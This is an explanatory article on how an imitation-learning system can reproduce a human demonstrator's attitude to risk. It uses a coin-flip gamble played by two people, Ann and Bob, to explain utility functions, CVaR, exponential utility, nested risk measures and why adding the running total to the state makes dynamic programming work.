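# What an Imitator Must Remember to Reproduce a Human's Attitude to Risk

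## What does it take to copy a person's attitude to risk?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the imitator learns to act from examples of someone else acting. The person or agent who supplies the examples is the demonstrator (many papers say "expert"). Engineers use imitation when good behaviour is easier to show than to define, as in driving, robotics and finance. Most standard methods aim to make the imitator do about as well as the demonstrator on average. An attitude to risk concerns what the average leaves out, such as how bad the worst outcomes are, so an imitator can match the average exactly and still get the attitude wrong.

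Two people can agree on what every outcome is worth and how likely it is, and still choose differently. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give the case of Nate and Kate, each planning a dinner. Both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant that doesn't take reservations more than twice as much as one at a mediocre restaurant that does, and both put their chance of getting a table at the fashionable one at 50%. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only these values and odds could not plan the evening correctly for both.

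Language-model agents already buy things for people. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that these agents never observe the buyer's preferences directly, but infer them from prompts, past behaviour and demographic data. Whether an agent should copy its user's attitude to risk is a separate question. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish agents that act as a user's proxy, which should copy the user's attitude, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude the developer fixes or limits.

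### Decisions in sequence

The usual model of a series of decisions is the Markov decision process, which comes from 1950s operations research. At each time step the decision maker is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and the action. For a driver crossing a city, the state is the junction and the time of day, the action is the next road, and the reward is minus the minutes spent on that road. How the driver reached the junction does not affect the traffic ahead.

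An episode is one run from start to finish. Its return is the sum of its rewards, G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H, where H is the number of steps. Some models discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor that shrinks with time. The running total is the reward collected so far in an episode.

Chance makes the return uncertain, so a way of acting produces a return distribution, a list of the possible returns with their probabilities. For the driver, this distribution gives the chance of a 20-minute trip, a 30-minute trip and so on. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, had mostly worked with the mean of this distribution. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) argued that the whole distribution matters. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe three bets that each have a mean of almost exactly 4.5, though few people would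 be indifferent between them. The first is a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1. The second is a coin flip that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The third is a ticket that has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 5,500,000 and otherwise loses 1.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the time step, though it may randomise. A history-dependent policy may also depend on earlier states, actions and rewards. Suppose the state is the dessert menu in front of a diner. A diner who orders tiramisu whenever it is on the menu follows a Markov policy, while one who orders it only if the bill so far is under 30 euros follows a history-dependent policy. If the menu also showed the bill so far, the second diner's policy would be Markov too, because the state would contain what the diner previously had to remember. A state with this kind of added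 information is called an augmented state.

The word "Markov" in the model's name describes only the environment. The person's choices can depend on the past even when the past has no effect on what the options will yield.

### Putting an attitude to risk into numbers

A utility function u assigns a value to each return, and a person who follows it picks the policy with the highest average utility. The curvature of u expresses the person's attitude to risk. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) compares a 5% chance of 1,000 with a certain 50. Both are worth 50 on average, but most people take the certain 50.

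A concave function, one that flattens as returns grow, reproduces that choice. Under the square root, the certain 50 has utility 7.07 and the lottery only 0.05 × 31.6 = 1.58. The sure amount that would be just as good as the lottery, its certainty equivalent, is 2.50. A linear function ranks the two options equally, which is what it means to be risk-neutral. A convex function, one that steepens, favours the lottery: if utility is the square of the return, the certain 50 scores 2,500 and the lottery 50,000, and its certainty equivalent is about 224. So concave stands for risk-averse and convex for risk-seeking. (Philosophers often state payoffs in units of utility to begin with, and on that convention anyone who maximises the average counts as risk-neutral. Operations researchers state payoffs in money or reward and let the curvature carry the attitude.)

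Some common attitudes to risk fit no utility function. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. Most people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. Both choices involve the same trade, an 11% chance of 1 million for a 10% chance of 5 million, because in each choice the remaining 89% pays the same under either option. Someone maximising expected utility would therefore accept the trade both times or reject it both times.

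Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes another approach and looks only at the bad end of the distribution. CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du,

where F⁻¹(u) is the return that marks off the worst fraction u. A commuter who plans around the worst one morning in ten, and asks how long the trip takes on average on those mornings, is using CVaR at level 0.1. At level 1 it is simply the mean. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz define CVaR as a loss, so that a high figure is bad; for returns the sign flips, and a high figure is good.

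### Two ways to imitate

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. Each training example pairs a state the demonstrator faced with the action they took, and training adjusts the imitator to give the demonstrated actions as high a probability as possible. If there are only a few states, the clone learns to take each action in each state as often as the demonstrator did. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a survey of driving systems, traces the modern versions back to an early example called ALVINN, a small neural network trained to follow a lane. The method is appealing because nobody has to put the skill into words. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

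Inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards that would explain the demonstrated behaviour, then plans with them. If a commuter always takes the river road, a clone learns to take the river road. With inverse reinforcement learning, we might infer that the commuter dislikes tolls, which is still useful to know in a city without a river. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied the method at scale, inferring people's route preferences from their trips and improving route quality by 16–24% worldwide.

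Most models of this kind assume that the demonstrator is risk-neutral. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, instead describe the demonstrator by a reward for the task and a separate utility function for the attitude to risk, because they expect people's choices to depend on past winnings. In their example, someone must choose between a certain 50 euros and a gamble that pays 150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they already have 1,000 euros in their wallet, and to take the 50 if they have earned nothing so far.

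### A gamble and two people

A smaller gamble with the same structure illustrates the whole problem. A player first flips a fair coin that pays 0 or 10. Both results lead to the same state, s, which therefore does not record how the coin fell. In s, the player chooses between "safe", which pays 4 for certain, and "risky", which pays 0 or 10 with equal chance. The return is the sum of the two payments.

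Ann plays safe when she is behind (the coin paid 0) and gambles when she is ahead (it paid 10). Bob gambles to catch up when he is behind and plays safe when he is ahead. Each of them acts optimally under some utility function.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Choice when behind | safe | risky |
| Choice when ahead | risky | safe |
| Returns and probabilities | 4 (1/2), 10 (1/4), 20 (1/4) | 0 (1/4), 10 (1/4), 14 (1/2) |
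| Mean return | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| CVaR at level 1/4 | 4 | 0 |
| CVaR at level 1/2 | 4 | 5 |
| Variance | 42.75 | 32.75 |

Ann and Bob have the same mean because both play risky half the time. The coin is worth 5 on average, risky is worth 5 and safe is worth 4, so each of them averages 5 + 4.5 = 9.5, regardless of when they play risky. A risk-neutral player would always choose risky and average 10, so Ann and Bob each give up half a point on average to get a distribution they like better.

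Ann likes one that never returns less than 4 and has a one-in-four chance of returning 20. Bob likes one that returns nothing a quarter of the time but reaches 14 half the time. It is hard to say which of them is more cautious, because Ann has the higher average over the worst quarter of outcomes (4 against 0), but Bob has the higher average over the worst half (5 against 4). Bob's returns also vary less.

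Ann and Bob have the same occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there at each time step. Both always reach s, and both choose safe half the time and risky half the time. Someone who recorded whole episodes could tell them apart after a few rounds, but someone who watched only what happens in s never could. A clone that sees only s can't tell them apart either.

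### Three aims of imitation

Whether an imitator of Ann has succeeded depends on what it was supposed to reproduce. The least demanding aim is to match her average return. If the reward is known, this means minimizing the gap between the imitator's average return and hers. The reward usually isn't known, so the standard approach is to keep the gap small under every possible reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) explain in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* that this is essentially the same as matching the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Bob imitates Ann perfectly by this standard.

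A stricter aim is to match the person's whole return distribution. The Wasserstein distance measures how far an imitator is from doing so. It is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, the curves that give, for each amount, the probability of a return no higher than that. From worst to best, Ann's four equally likely outcomes are 4, 4, 10 and 20, and Bob's are 0, 10, 14 and 14. The gaps between them are 4, 6, 4 and 6, so the distance is their average, 5, which is large for a game in which nobody can win more than 20. Lazzati and Metelli show that the difference in means can never exceed this distance, and that the difference in CVaR at level α can never exceed the distance divided by α. An imitator that comes close to the person's distribution therefore also comes close to their average and their bad tail, though the guarantee for the tail weakens as α gets smaller.

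The third aim is to make the choices the person would make in new circumstances. Suppose the coin now pays 0 or 7, and Ann gets 7. If she has a bill of 4 to pay and gambles freely once she can cover it, she will play risky. If her caution instead fades gradually as her winnings grow, she might still play safe at 7. Both accounts fit everything she did in the original game, so an imitator could reproduce her return distribution there perfectly and still guess wrong here. To predict her choice, it needs something closer to her reasons. In their work on utilities, Lazzati and Metelli state that an inferred utility function predicts a person's behaviour in a new environment if it makes the same policies optimal there as the person's own utility function.

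This third aim assumes that people carry one attitude from one situation to the next, which is doubtful when the situations are very different. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, had 254 people choose between guaranteed sums and chances of winning 10 dollars, fill in a questionnaire about taking risks, and describe two risky dilemmas from their own lives, such as a change of career. The participants then said which of two pieces of advice they preferred, one from a fairly bold language model and one from a fairly cautious one. Their questionnaire answers predicted whether they preferred the bolder advice, but their lottery choices did not. An imitator that has learned how Ann gambles with small sums may well predict what she does when the coin pays 7, but there is much less reason to trust its predictions about her career.

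Ann's choices depend on a coin that s does not show, so an imitator must get that information from somewhere else to play as she does. How much of the past it must remember may depend on whether it aims to earn her average return, reproduce her return distribution, or choose as she would in a game she has never played.

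## Which attitudes to risk can be followed without remembering past rewards?

A player can forget past rewards if they never affect which action is best. Suppose a player reaches a state with a running total of y and will collect a further, uncertain amount X before the episode ends, so the return is y + X. If the same action is best for every y, an imitator that sees only the state and the time step can copy the player exactly. In the gamble, y is 0 or 10, depending on the coin, and the player chooses whether X is a certain 4 or an even chance of 0 or 10.

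### Attitudes that ignore the running total

Risk neutrality is the simplest attitude to follow without remembering past rewards. The average of y + X is y plus the average of X, so the running total y adds the same amount to every option's average and doesn't change their order. A risk-neutral player compares an average of 5 for the risky option with 4 for the safe one when behind, and 15 with 14 when ahead, so they play risky both times.

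The same fact makes planning easy. Dynamic programming, the standard method, starts at the last step, finds the best action in each state, and works backwards. If V_t(s) is the best average reward still obtainable from state s at step t, then

V_t(s) = max_a { r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V_{t+1}(s′) },

where r(s,a) is the reward for action a, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Nothing in this equation, the Bellman equation, refers to rewards already received.

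Exponential utility allows for caution and still lets the player forget. The utility function is u(x) = −e^(−λx), where a larger λ means a stronger aversion to risk. (A similar function, e^(λx), describes someone who seeks risk.) Exponentials turn sums into products, so

E[u(y + X)] = e^(−λy) · E[u(X)].

The running total now multiplies every option's value by the same positive number, which again leaves the order of the options unchanged. The certainty equivalent of X is −(1/λ) ln E[e^(−λX)], and adding 10 to the running total raises it by exactly 10. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) shows how to plan for such a player. The only change to the Bellman equation is that the certainty equivalent of the next state's value replaces its average.

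In the gamble, risky has a certainty equivalent of 4.38 at λ = 0.05, 3.80 at λ = 0.1 and 2.83 at λ = 0.2. Safe is always worth 4, so the player switches from risky to safe near λ = 0.082. For small λ, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz approximate the certainty equivalent as the mean minus λ/2 times the variance, which puts the switch at 0.08. The player switches at the same λ whether behind or ahead, so no exponential utility explains Ann's or Bob's choices.

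*Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) applies exponential utility to hedging, which means trading to offset the risk of a position one already holds. Under this utility, an early loss does not change later trades, so a trading desk can choose them using only its current position and the market, without a record of past gains and losses.

The drawback is that λ is hard to choose, and its effect depends on the size of the stakes. A player with λ = 0.05 takes the risky option in the original gamble. If every payment doubles, the switch to the safe option comes at λ = 0.041 instead of 0.082, so the same player plays safe. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, note that practitioners often prefer CVaR and similar measures for reasons like these, even though exponential utility is much easier to plan with.

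As λ grows without limit, the certainty equivalent falls to the worst possible outcome (*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, 2025). Someone who cares only about the worst case doesn't need to remember past rewards either, and can play safe in the gamble however the coin landed.

### Discounting and the clock

Discounting complicates the exponential case slightly. Suppose the return weights the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is below 1 and the first step is t = 0. At step t, everything still to come carries a factor of γ^t, so the player's utility is

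−e^(−λy) · E[e^(−λγ^t X)],

where y is the discounted reward so far and X is the future reward, discounted back only to step t. The running total still cancels, but the player now acts as if the coefficient were λγ^t, which shrinks over time. Marthe and his co-authors credit Chung and Sobel (1987) with the method of planning with a different exponential at each step.

*A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (Jaquette, 1976) contains an example of this effect, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through. A player chooses between two gambles every second step. The bold one pays 0 or 4 with equal chance, and the cautious one pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The bold gamble has the higher mean, 2 against 1.4, but an exponential player prefers the cautious one whenever the coefficient is above about 0.456. With λ = 1 and γ = 1/2, the effective coefficient is 1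 at the first choice, 1/4 at the second and 1/16 at the third. The player therefore picks the cautious gamble at the first choice and the bold one at every later choice, whatever the first gamble paid.

This player turns bold after the first gamble whether they win or lose it, although someone who saw them win might think the win made the difference. An imitator could therefore copy the player by tracking the time step, without any record of rewards. A Markov policy can do this because its rule may change with the time step, but a policy that uses the same rule at every step can't.

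### When nothing is left to chance

In a deterministic environment, every fixed plan leads to one known return, and a player with an increasing utility function prefers higher returns to lower ones. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the optimal policies are then the same as a risk-neutral player's, so a Markov policy is enough for any such utility function. If the coin always paid 0 and risky always paid 10, Ann and Bob would both play risky, and we couldn't tell from their choices how their attitudes to risk differ.

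### Why the exponential family is so special

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) shows that dynamic programming can't handle other attitudes to risk without adding something to the state, even if the planner stores the entire distribution of future reward for each state and step instead of one number. The planner works backwards as before, and in each state picks the action whose distribution gets the highest score. The score could be the mean, CVaR, the median or anything else that assigns a number to a distribution.

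Their theorem assumes a finite number of steps and no discounting. It also assumes that the score is continuous, in the sense that a small change in the distribution, measured by Wasserstein distance, changes the score only slightly. Under these assumptions, the only scores that the procedure optimises in every Markov decision process are the mean and the exponential certainty equivalents, for risk-averse and risk-seeking players alike. (A score that ranks all distributions in the same order as one of these counts as the same score.)

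The proof starts from the fact that the procedure chooses an action in one state without taking into account what might have happened in other states. So if distribution A scores higher than distribution B, a mixture of A and a third distribution must score higher than the same mixture with B in place of A. This is the independence property, and CVaR violates it. A player who uses CVaR at level 0.9 and considers the choice in s on its own values risky at 4.44 and prefers it to the certain 4. Now suppose that a fair coin flip before the choice decides whether the game ends with nothing. Before the flip, a plan to play risky is worth 1.67 and a plan to play safe is worth 1.78, so the player now prefers safe.

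The procedure also ignores the reward collected on the way to a state, so if A scores higher than B, adding the same amount to every outcome of both must not put B ahead. Ann violates this requirement, called the translation property, because she prefers a certain 4 to an even chance of 0 or 10, but an even chance of 10 or 20 to a certain 14. For each property, Marthe and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which a score that lacks the property leads the procedure to a wrong choice.

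By a classic theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a continuous score with the independence property ranks distributions by the average of some utility function f. It remains to find out which f also have the translation property. Let φ(h) be the certainty equivalent of a fair coin that pays 0 or h. Translation means that someone who already has x must value the coin at x + φ(h), so for every x

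f(x + φ(h)) = ½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h).

Differentiating twice with respect to h and then setting h to 0 gives f″(x) = k f′(x), where k = 4φ″(0) is the same number for every x. If k is zero, f is a straight line, and otherwise it is an exponential.

The theorem concerns what this procedure can optimise, which is not quite the same as what a Markov policy can achieve. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues make use of a measure that lies between the two, the entropic value at risk. At level α it is the largest value, over all positive λ, of

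(certainty equivalent of the return at λ) − (1/λ) ln(1/α).

The best policy is the one an exponential player would choose with the λ that gives the largest value, so it can be Markov. The measure is never higher than CVaR at the same level, so it is a cautious substitute for CVaR. Someone who planned with it from the start could play the gamble without looking at the coin, but might not play the way a CVaR player does.

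Other attitudes require a larger state and often much more computing. In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, Wang and Chapman (2021) report their own comparison of exponential utility with CVaR. Planning for a simulated thermostat took 2 minutes with exponential utility and 25 minutes with CVaR. For a simulated stormwater system, it took 10 minutes with exponential utility and 136 hours with CVaR. Their code was not built for speed, but the gap is still a good reason for engineers to choose exponential utility, even when it doesn't describe anyone's attitude very well.

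### Constant, decreasing and increasing risk aversion

Economists had a name for the condition in the theorem long before anyone applied it to reinforcement learning. The Arrow–Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion, named after Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, is

A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x).

The coefficient of absolute risk aversion at x measures how sharply the utility function bends there, relative to its slope. The equation f″ = k f′ means that this coefficient is the same at every x. A player who maximises expected utility can therefore ignore the running total in every environment only if their absolute risk aversion is constant. This includes risk-neutral players, whose absolute risk aversion is zero.

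If absolute risk aversion decreases with wealth, someone who accepts a gamble at one level of wealth also accepts it at every higher level. Square root utility has this property, with A(x) = 1/(2x), and it reproduces Ann's choices. She chooses safe when she is behind and risky when she is ahead. When she is behind, safe has an expected utility of 2 and risky has 1.58. When she is ahead, risky has 3.82 and safe has 3.74. Her coefficient A is 0.125 at a total of 4 and 0.036 at a total of 14. The coefficient at which an exponential player would switch between safe and risky, 0.082, is between these two values.

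Bob's risk aversion increases with his total. The utility function x − 0.02x², which rises throughout the range of the game, reproduces his choices. The risky option has the higher expected utility when he is behind (4.00 against 3.68), and the safe option does when he is ahead (10.08 against 10.00). His coefficient of absolute risk aversion rises from 0.048 at a total of 4 to 0.091 at a total of 14. Bob need not like risk to gamble when he is behind. With this utility function he is risk-averse at every total, but when he is behind his aversion is too weak to make him give up the extra point that the risky option yields on average.

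Ann would lose little by forgetting her past rewards. With the square root as her utility function, her policy is as good to her as a guaranteed 8.46. The best Markov policy is to play safe every time, which is as good as a guaranteed 8.24, so she would lose 0.22, or less than 3%. The loss can be larger in other environments. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in one environment with rewards of at most 1 per step, the best Markov policy falls 0.5 short of the optimum in expected utility. But even where the loss is small, a policy that always plays safe is a poor copy of Ann, because she gambles half the time.

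### Judging risk one step at a time

So far, the player has judged the return as a whole. A nested risk measure instead judges risk separately at each step. Ruszczyński (2010), in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, developed dynamic programming for measures of this kind. For three rewards, a nested measure has the form

ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂ + ρ(r₃))),

where ρ is a one-step measure such as CVaR, and each inner ρ uses what the player will know by then. At the last step, the player replaces the uncertain reward with a sure amount that ρ counts as equally good. One step earlier, the player treats that sure amount as part of the reward and applies ρ again, and so on back to the start.

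For CVaR and most other common choices of ρ, adding the same amount to every outcome raises ρ by that amount. The running total therefore does not affect which action is best at each step, as for a risk-neutral player, and a Markov policy is optimal.

A nested CVaR player at level 0.75 values an option by averaging the worst three quarters of its outcomes at each step. For the risky option in s, these are all the cases in which it gives 0 and half of the cases in which it gives 10, so its value is (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 10)/0.75 = 3.33. The safe option gives 4, so the player chooses it. If the player is already 10 ahead, the two values rise to 13.33 and 14, and the player still chooses the safe option.

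A player who instead applies CVaR at the same level to the final total would prefer Bob's policy, which scores 8.00, to playing safe both times, which scores 7.33. This player would therefore gamble when behind and play safe when ahead, and would need to remember the coin. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz remark that nesting and judging the total are equivalent when there is no discounting. This is true for exponential utility but not for CVaR, because the two methods lead to different choices in this gamble, which has no discounting.

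With discounting, the two approaches differ even for exponential utility. In Jaquette's example, the player who judged the total was cautious once and then bold. The nested player applies the full coefficient of 1 at every choice, so it is always cautious, and an imitator of it would not even need to track the time.

### Do nested measures describe a person?

The main argument for nested measures is that they keep a player from abandoning their own plans. *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* (Shapiro and Pichler, 2016) states the basic idea of time consistency, which is that a policy designed at the first stage should not change at later stages. An earlier paper, *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming* (Shapiro, 2008), says that the best policy in each state should not depend on states that can no longer happen.

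*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example of someone who violates the principle. A player at the start can go right, which pays 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice, between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1. The player uses CVaR at level 0.1. Seen from the start, the worst tenth of outcomes are those that follow the second choice. They average 0.7 with the gamble and 0 without it, so the player plans to gamble. On reaching the second choice, the player applies CVaR at level 0.1 again, but only to the outcomes still possible. The worst tenth of the gamble is now the loss of 2, so the player takes the certain 0 instead.

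The player can avoid this by committing to the original plan, which means judging the second choice by its effect on the distribution as seen from the start. Alternatively, the player can use the nested measure, which takes the later choice into account from the beginning. The nested measure seems the more natural model of someone whose attitude stays the same over time, because it uses the same level at every step and does not depend on outcomes that have become impossible. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) also cites a theorem that supports using it, which shows that under a few basic conditions every time-consistent risk measure has the nested form.

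However, a person can stick to their plans without judging risk step by step. Ann plans to play safe if she falls behind and to gamble if she gets ahead, and she still wants to follow that plan after the coin lands. The same is true of any player who maximises the expected utility of the final total and remembers the running total. A player who reapplies CVaR to whatever is left is not time-consistent, but Ann and a nested player both are, so time consistency is no reason to prefer the nested player to Ann.

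The nested measure also expresses a different attitude to risk from a measure applied to the final total. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues object that it doesn't optimise the risk measure it starts from, and that its value depends on more than the return distribution. Bob's distribution shows the second problem. If a single draw pays 0, 10 or 14 with Bob's probabilities, CVaR at level 0.75 is 8.00. When the same returns arise in two steps, as they do in the gamble, nested CVaR at the same level is 6.89. Someone saving for a house deposit, who cares only about the final amount, has no reason to value the two differently, though someone who has to live through each step might.

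Nesting can also make a player extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend their example by adding a small risk to both options at the second choice: the player loses 5 if three one-in-ten chances all occur in a row. At the start, the chance of that loss is one in 10,000. But a nested CVaR player at level 0.1 considers only the worst tenth of outcomes at each step, so it treats each one-in-ten branch as certain. The player therefore accepts a sure loss of 4 at the start rather than go right and almost certainly win something.

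According to *Distributional Deep Hedging*, the exponential family is the only family of measures that are time-consistent and depend only on the distribution of the final total, if a sure gain must also raise the value by exactly its own amount and the measure must account for every possible loss. This result doesn't apply to Ann. When she faces a gamble, an extra 10 is worth more than 10 to her because it also makes her less afraid of losing.

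Gagne and Dayan simulated a walk along a grid above a lava pit to distinguish the different kinds of CVaR player. The reward is 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling into the lava. Any move can make the player slip down a row, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so. At a CVaR level of 0.18, the player who commits to a plan heads for the right exit from every row. The player who reapplies CVaR to the rewards still to come also sets out for the right exit, but turns back after slipping. The nested player gives up at the start.

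They fitted their models to the choices of 792 people from an existing experiment instead of testing people on this grid. In that experiment, each person made two choices in a row and then received one point or nothing, and repeated this 200 times. A CVaR model explained the choices of 40% of the people better than a model based on averages alone. But all three versions of CVaR fitted equally well, because a task with only two steps and a single reward at the end can't distinguish them.

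## How does adding the running total to the state make planning work again?

Dynamic programming looks for one best action in s, but Ann and Bob each need two, one for when the coin has paid 0 and one for when it has paid 10. Splitting s into two states, "s with 0 so far" and "s with 10 so far", fixes this. A planner can then choose an action in each state, and working backwards from the end gives the right answer again.

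### Summaries of the past

The idea dates to 1977, when David Kreps published *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, I*. He studied decision makers whose utility can be any function of the whole sequence of states they pass through. In the worst case, such a person has to remember everything that happened along the way, but usually a few facts are enough. Wang and Chapman trace the technique of adding such facts to the state to a 1977 paper that proposed a "summary space" for expected-utility problems. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Pires, Rowland and colleagues credit Kreps with outlining something close to the running total in 1977, for rewards without discounting.

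The modern version comes from two later papers, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz survey. Bäuerle and Ott (2011) used the running total to plan for CVaR, and Bäuerle and Rieder (2014) did the same for utility functions in general, over finite and infinite horizons.

### Why the running total is enough

Suppose an episode ends at time T and a player wants to maximize the average of U(G) for some utility function U. To choose well, the player needs to know only the current state s, the time step and the running total y. The proof starts at the end of the episode and works backwards.

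At time T, the return is simply y. The player's utility is therefore U(y), no matter how they got there.

One step earlier, the player takes an action, collects a reward r and ends with y + r. The probabilities of the rewards depend only on the state and the action. Two players with the same state and total therefore face the same choice between lotteries, and the same action is best for both, even if their pasts differ.

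Suppose that, from step t + 1 onwards, the best average utility a player can still obtain depends only on the state and the total. At step t, with state s and total y, an action leads to a next state s′ and a new total y + r, with probabilities that depend only on s and the action. The best action at step t, and the average utility it gives, therefore depend only on s and y. The same argument applies to every earlier step. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an average over several actions can't be better than the best of them.

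The proof also shows how to plan:

V_T(s, y) = U(y),

V_t(s, y) = max_a E[ V_{t+1}(s′, y + r) ].

Unlike the ordinary Bellman equation, this one adds the reward to the running total instead of keeping it as a separate term, and it applies the utility function only once, at the end.

With the square root as the utility function, this recursion reproduces Ann's choices:

| Running total in s | Safe | Risky | Best choice |
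|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √4 = 2 | (√0 + √10)/2 = 1.581 | safe |
| 10 | √14 = 3.742 | (√10 + √20)/2 = 3.817 | risky |

Before the coin lands, the game is worth (2 + 3.817)/2 = 2.909 to her. The best Markov policy, which always plays safe, is worth 2.871.

Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a shorter proof. They replace each reward r by the change in utility that it causes, U(y + r) − U(y). When a player adds up these changes over an episode, everything in the middle cancels:

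[U(r₁) − U(0)] + [U(r₁ + r₂) − U(r₁)] + … = U(G) − U(0).

Maximising the average of the new rewards therefore also maximises average utility. This turns the cautious player's problem into a risk-neutral one with a larger state, so any ordinary risk-neutral planning method will solve it. For Ann, winning 10 in s is worth 3.162 if she has nothing and only 1.310 if she already has 10. The 4 from playing safe loses proportionally more of its value, falling from 2 to 0.579, so she starts to gamble once she is ahead.

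### A threshold for the worst outcomes

CVaR is not an average utility, so the recursion doesn't apply to it directly. However, it is the largest of a family of quantities that the recursion can handle:

CVaR_α(G) = max_z { z − E[(z − G)⁺]/α }.

Here z is a threshold, and (z − G)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return G is below z, or zero if it isn't.

Raising z slightly increases the first term by the same amount, but it also increases the shortfall whenever the return is below z. The expression therefore rises while the chance of a return below z is less than α and falls once that chance is greater than α, so the best threshold is the return that marks off the worst fraction α of outcomes. At this threshold, the average shortfall divided by α is the gap between z and the average of those worst outcomes. Subtracting this gap from z leaves their average, which is CVaR.

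A CVaR player has to choose both a policy and a threshold z, and can consider them in either order. For a fixed z, the best policy has the smallest average shortfall below z. Finding it is an expected-utility problem with U(x) = −(z − x)⁺, which the recursion solves. The planner repeats this for other thresholds and keeps the best result.

CVaR at level 0.75 reproduces Bob's choices. His best threshold is 14:

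| Running total in s | Distance to 14 | Average shortfall if safe | Average shortfall if risky | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 10 | 9 | risky |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 | safe |

His average shortfall is (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5, so his CVaR is 14 − 4.5/0.75 = 8.0. The best Markov policy is again to play safe every time, which has an average shortfall of 5 and a CVaR of 7.33. Thresholds of 10 and 20 both give 6.67, and a threshold of 4 gives 4. The planner needs to try only the returns that can actually occur, because between those returns the expression for any given policy is linear in the threshold.

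Bob has to remember one number, his distance from 14. Ann is most cautious when her running total is lowest, but Bob is cautious only when 14 is within reach, because his utility function here bends only at 14. Below that threshold, each point is worth the same to him. When he is behind, neither option can take him past 14, so he takes the one with the higher average. When he is ahead, playing safe brings him exactly to 14 and any further winnings are worth nothing to him, so he has no reason to gamble.

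The optimal policy also depends on the level α. Bob's policy is the only optimal one for levels between 0.5 and about 0.92. Above that range, the best threshold is 20 and the player always gambles. Below about 0.42, the best threshold is 4 and the player plays safe when behind, just as Ann does. When ahead with 10 in hand, this very cautious player has already passed the threshold and is indifferent between the options, so an imitator could easily infer from their gambles that they prefer risk.

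The player must also keep the threshold they chose at the start. Wang and Chapman point out that the best threshold depends on the initial state and on α, which makes this a precommitment policy. If Bob instead worked out his CVaR afresh after the coin landed, he would play safe both times, as the nested player does. (Another approach lets the risk level change during the episode instead of tracking the distance to a threshold.)

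Choosing the best number in advance works for other attitudes too. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz apply it to all optimised certainty equivalents, which have the form

max_η { η + E[u(G − η)] }.

In an optimized certainty equivalent, η can be interpreted as the amount the decision maker consumes today, leaving the rest of the income uncertain. CVaR and the exponential certainty equivalent are both optimized certainty equivalents.

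### Giving credit before the end

In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the player gets no reward until the end, when the final shortfall is known. A planner that knows all the probabilities can handle this delay, but a system that learns by trial and error has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to the result.

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, instead give credit at each step for the amount by which the shortfall shrinks. Bob starts 14 short. If the coin pays 10, he gets a credit of 10 and is 4 short. The safe option then earns a credit of 4. The risky option pays 10 half the time, but only 4 of that counts, so its average credit is 2. If the coin pays 0, Bob is still 14 short, so the safe option earns a credit of 4 and the risky option an average of 5. The credits add up to the initial shortfall minus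 the final one, so they lead to the same choices as before. Chávez and Li use the same cancellation, but with the square root instead of the shortfall.

The change matters even more in problems with discounting and no fixed end. Without the credits, the recursion contains no reward, so the value of each state is just the discount factor γ times the average value of the next state. Applying the recursion repeatedly shrinks any bounded starting guess to zero, whatever the environment. Bäuerle and Ott avoid this by allowing only starting guesses from a special class of unbounded functions. Muni and colleagues prove that with the credits, the recursion converges to the right values from every bounded starting guess.

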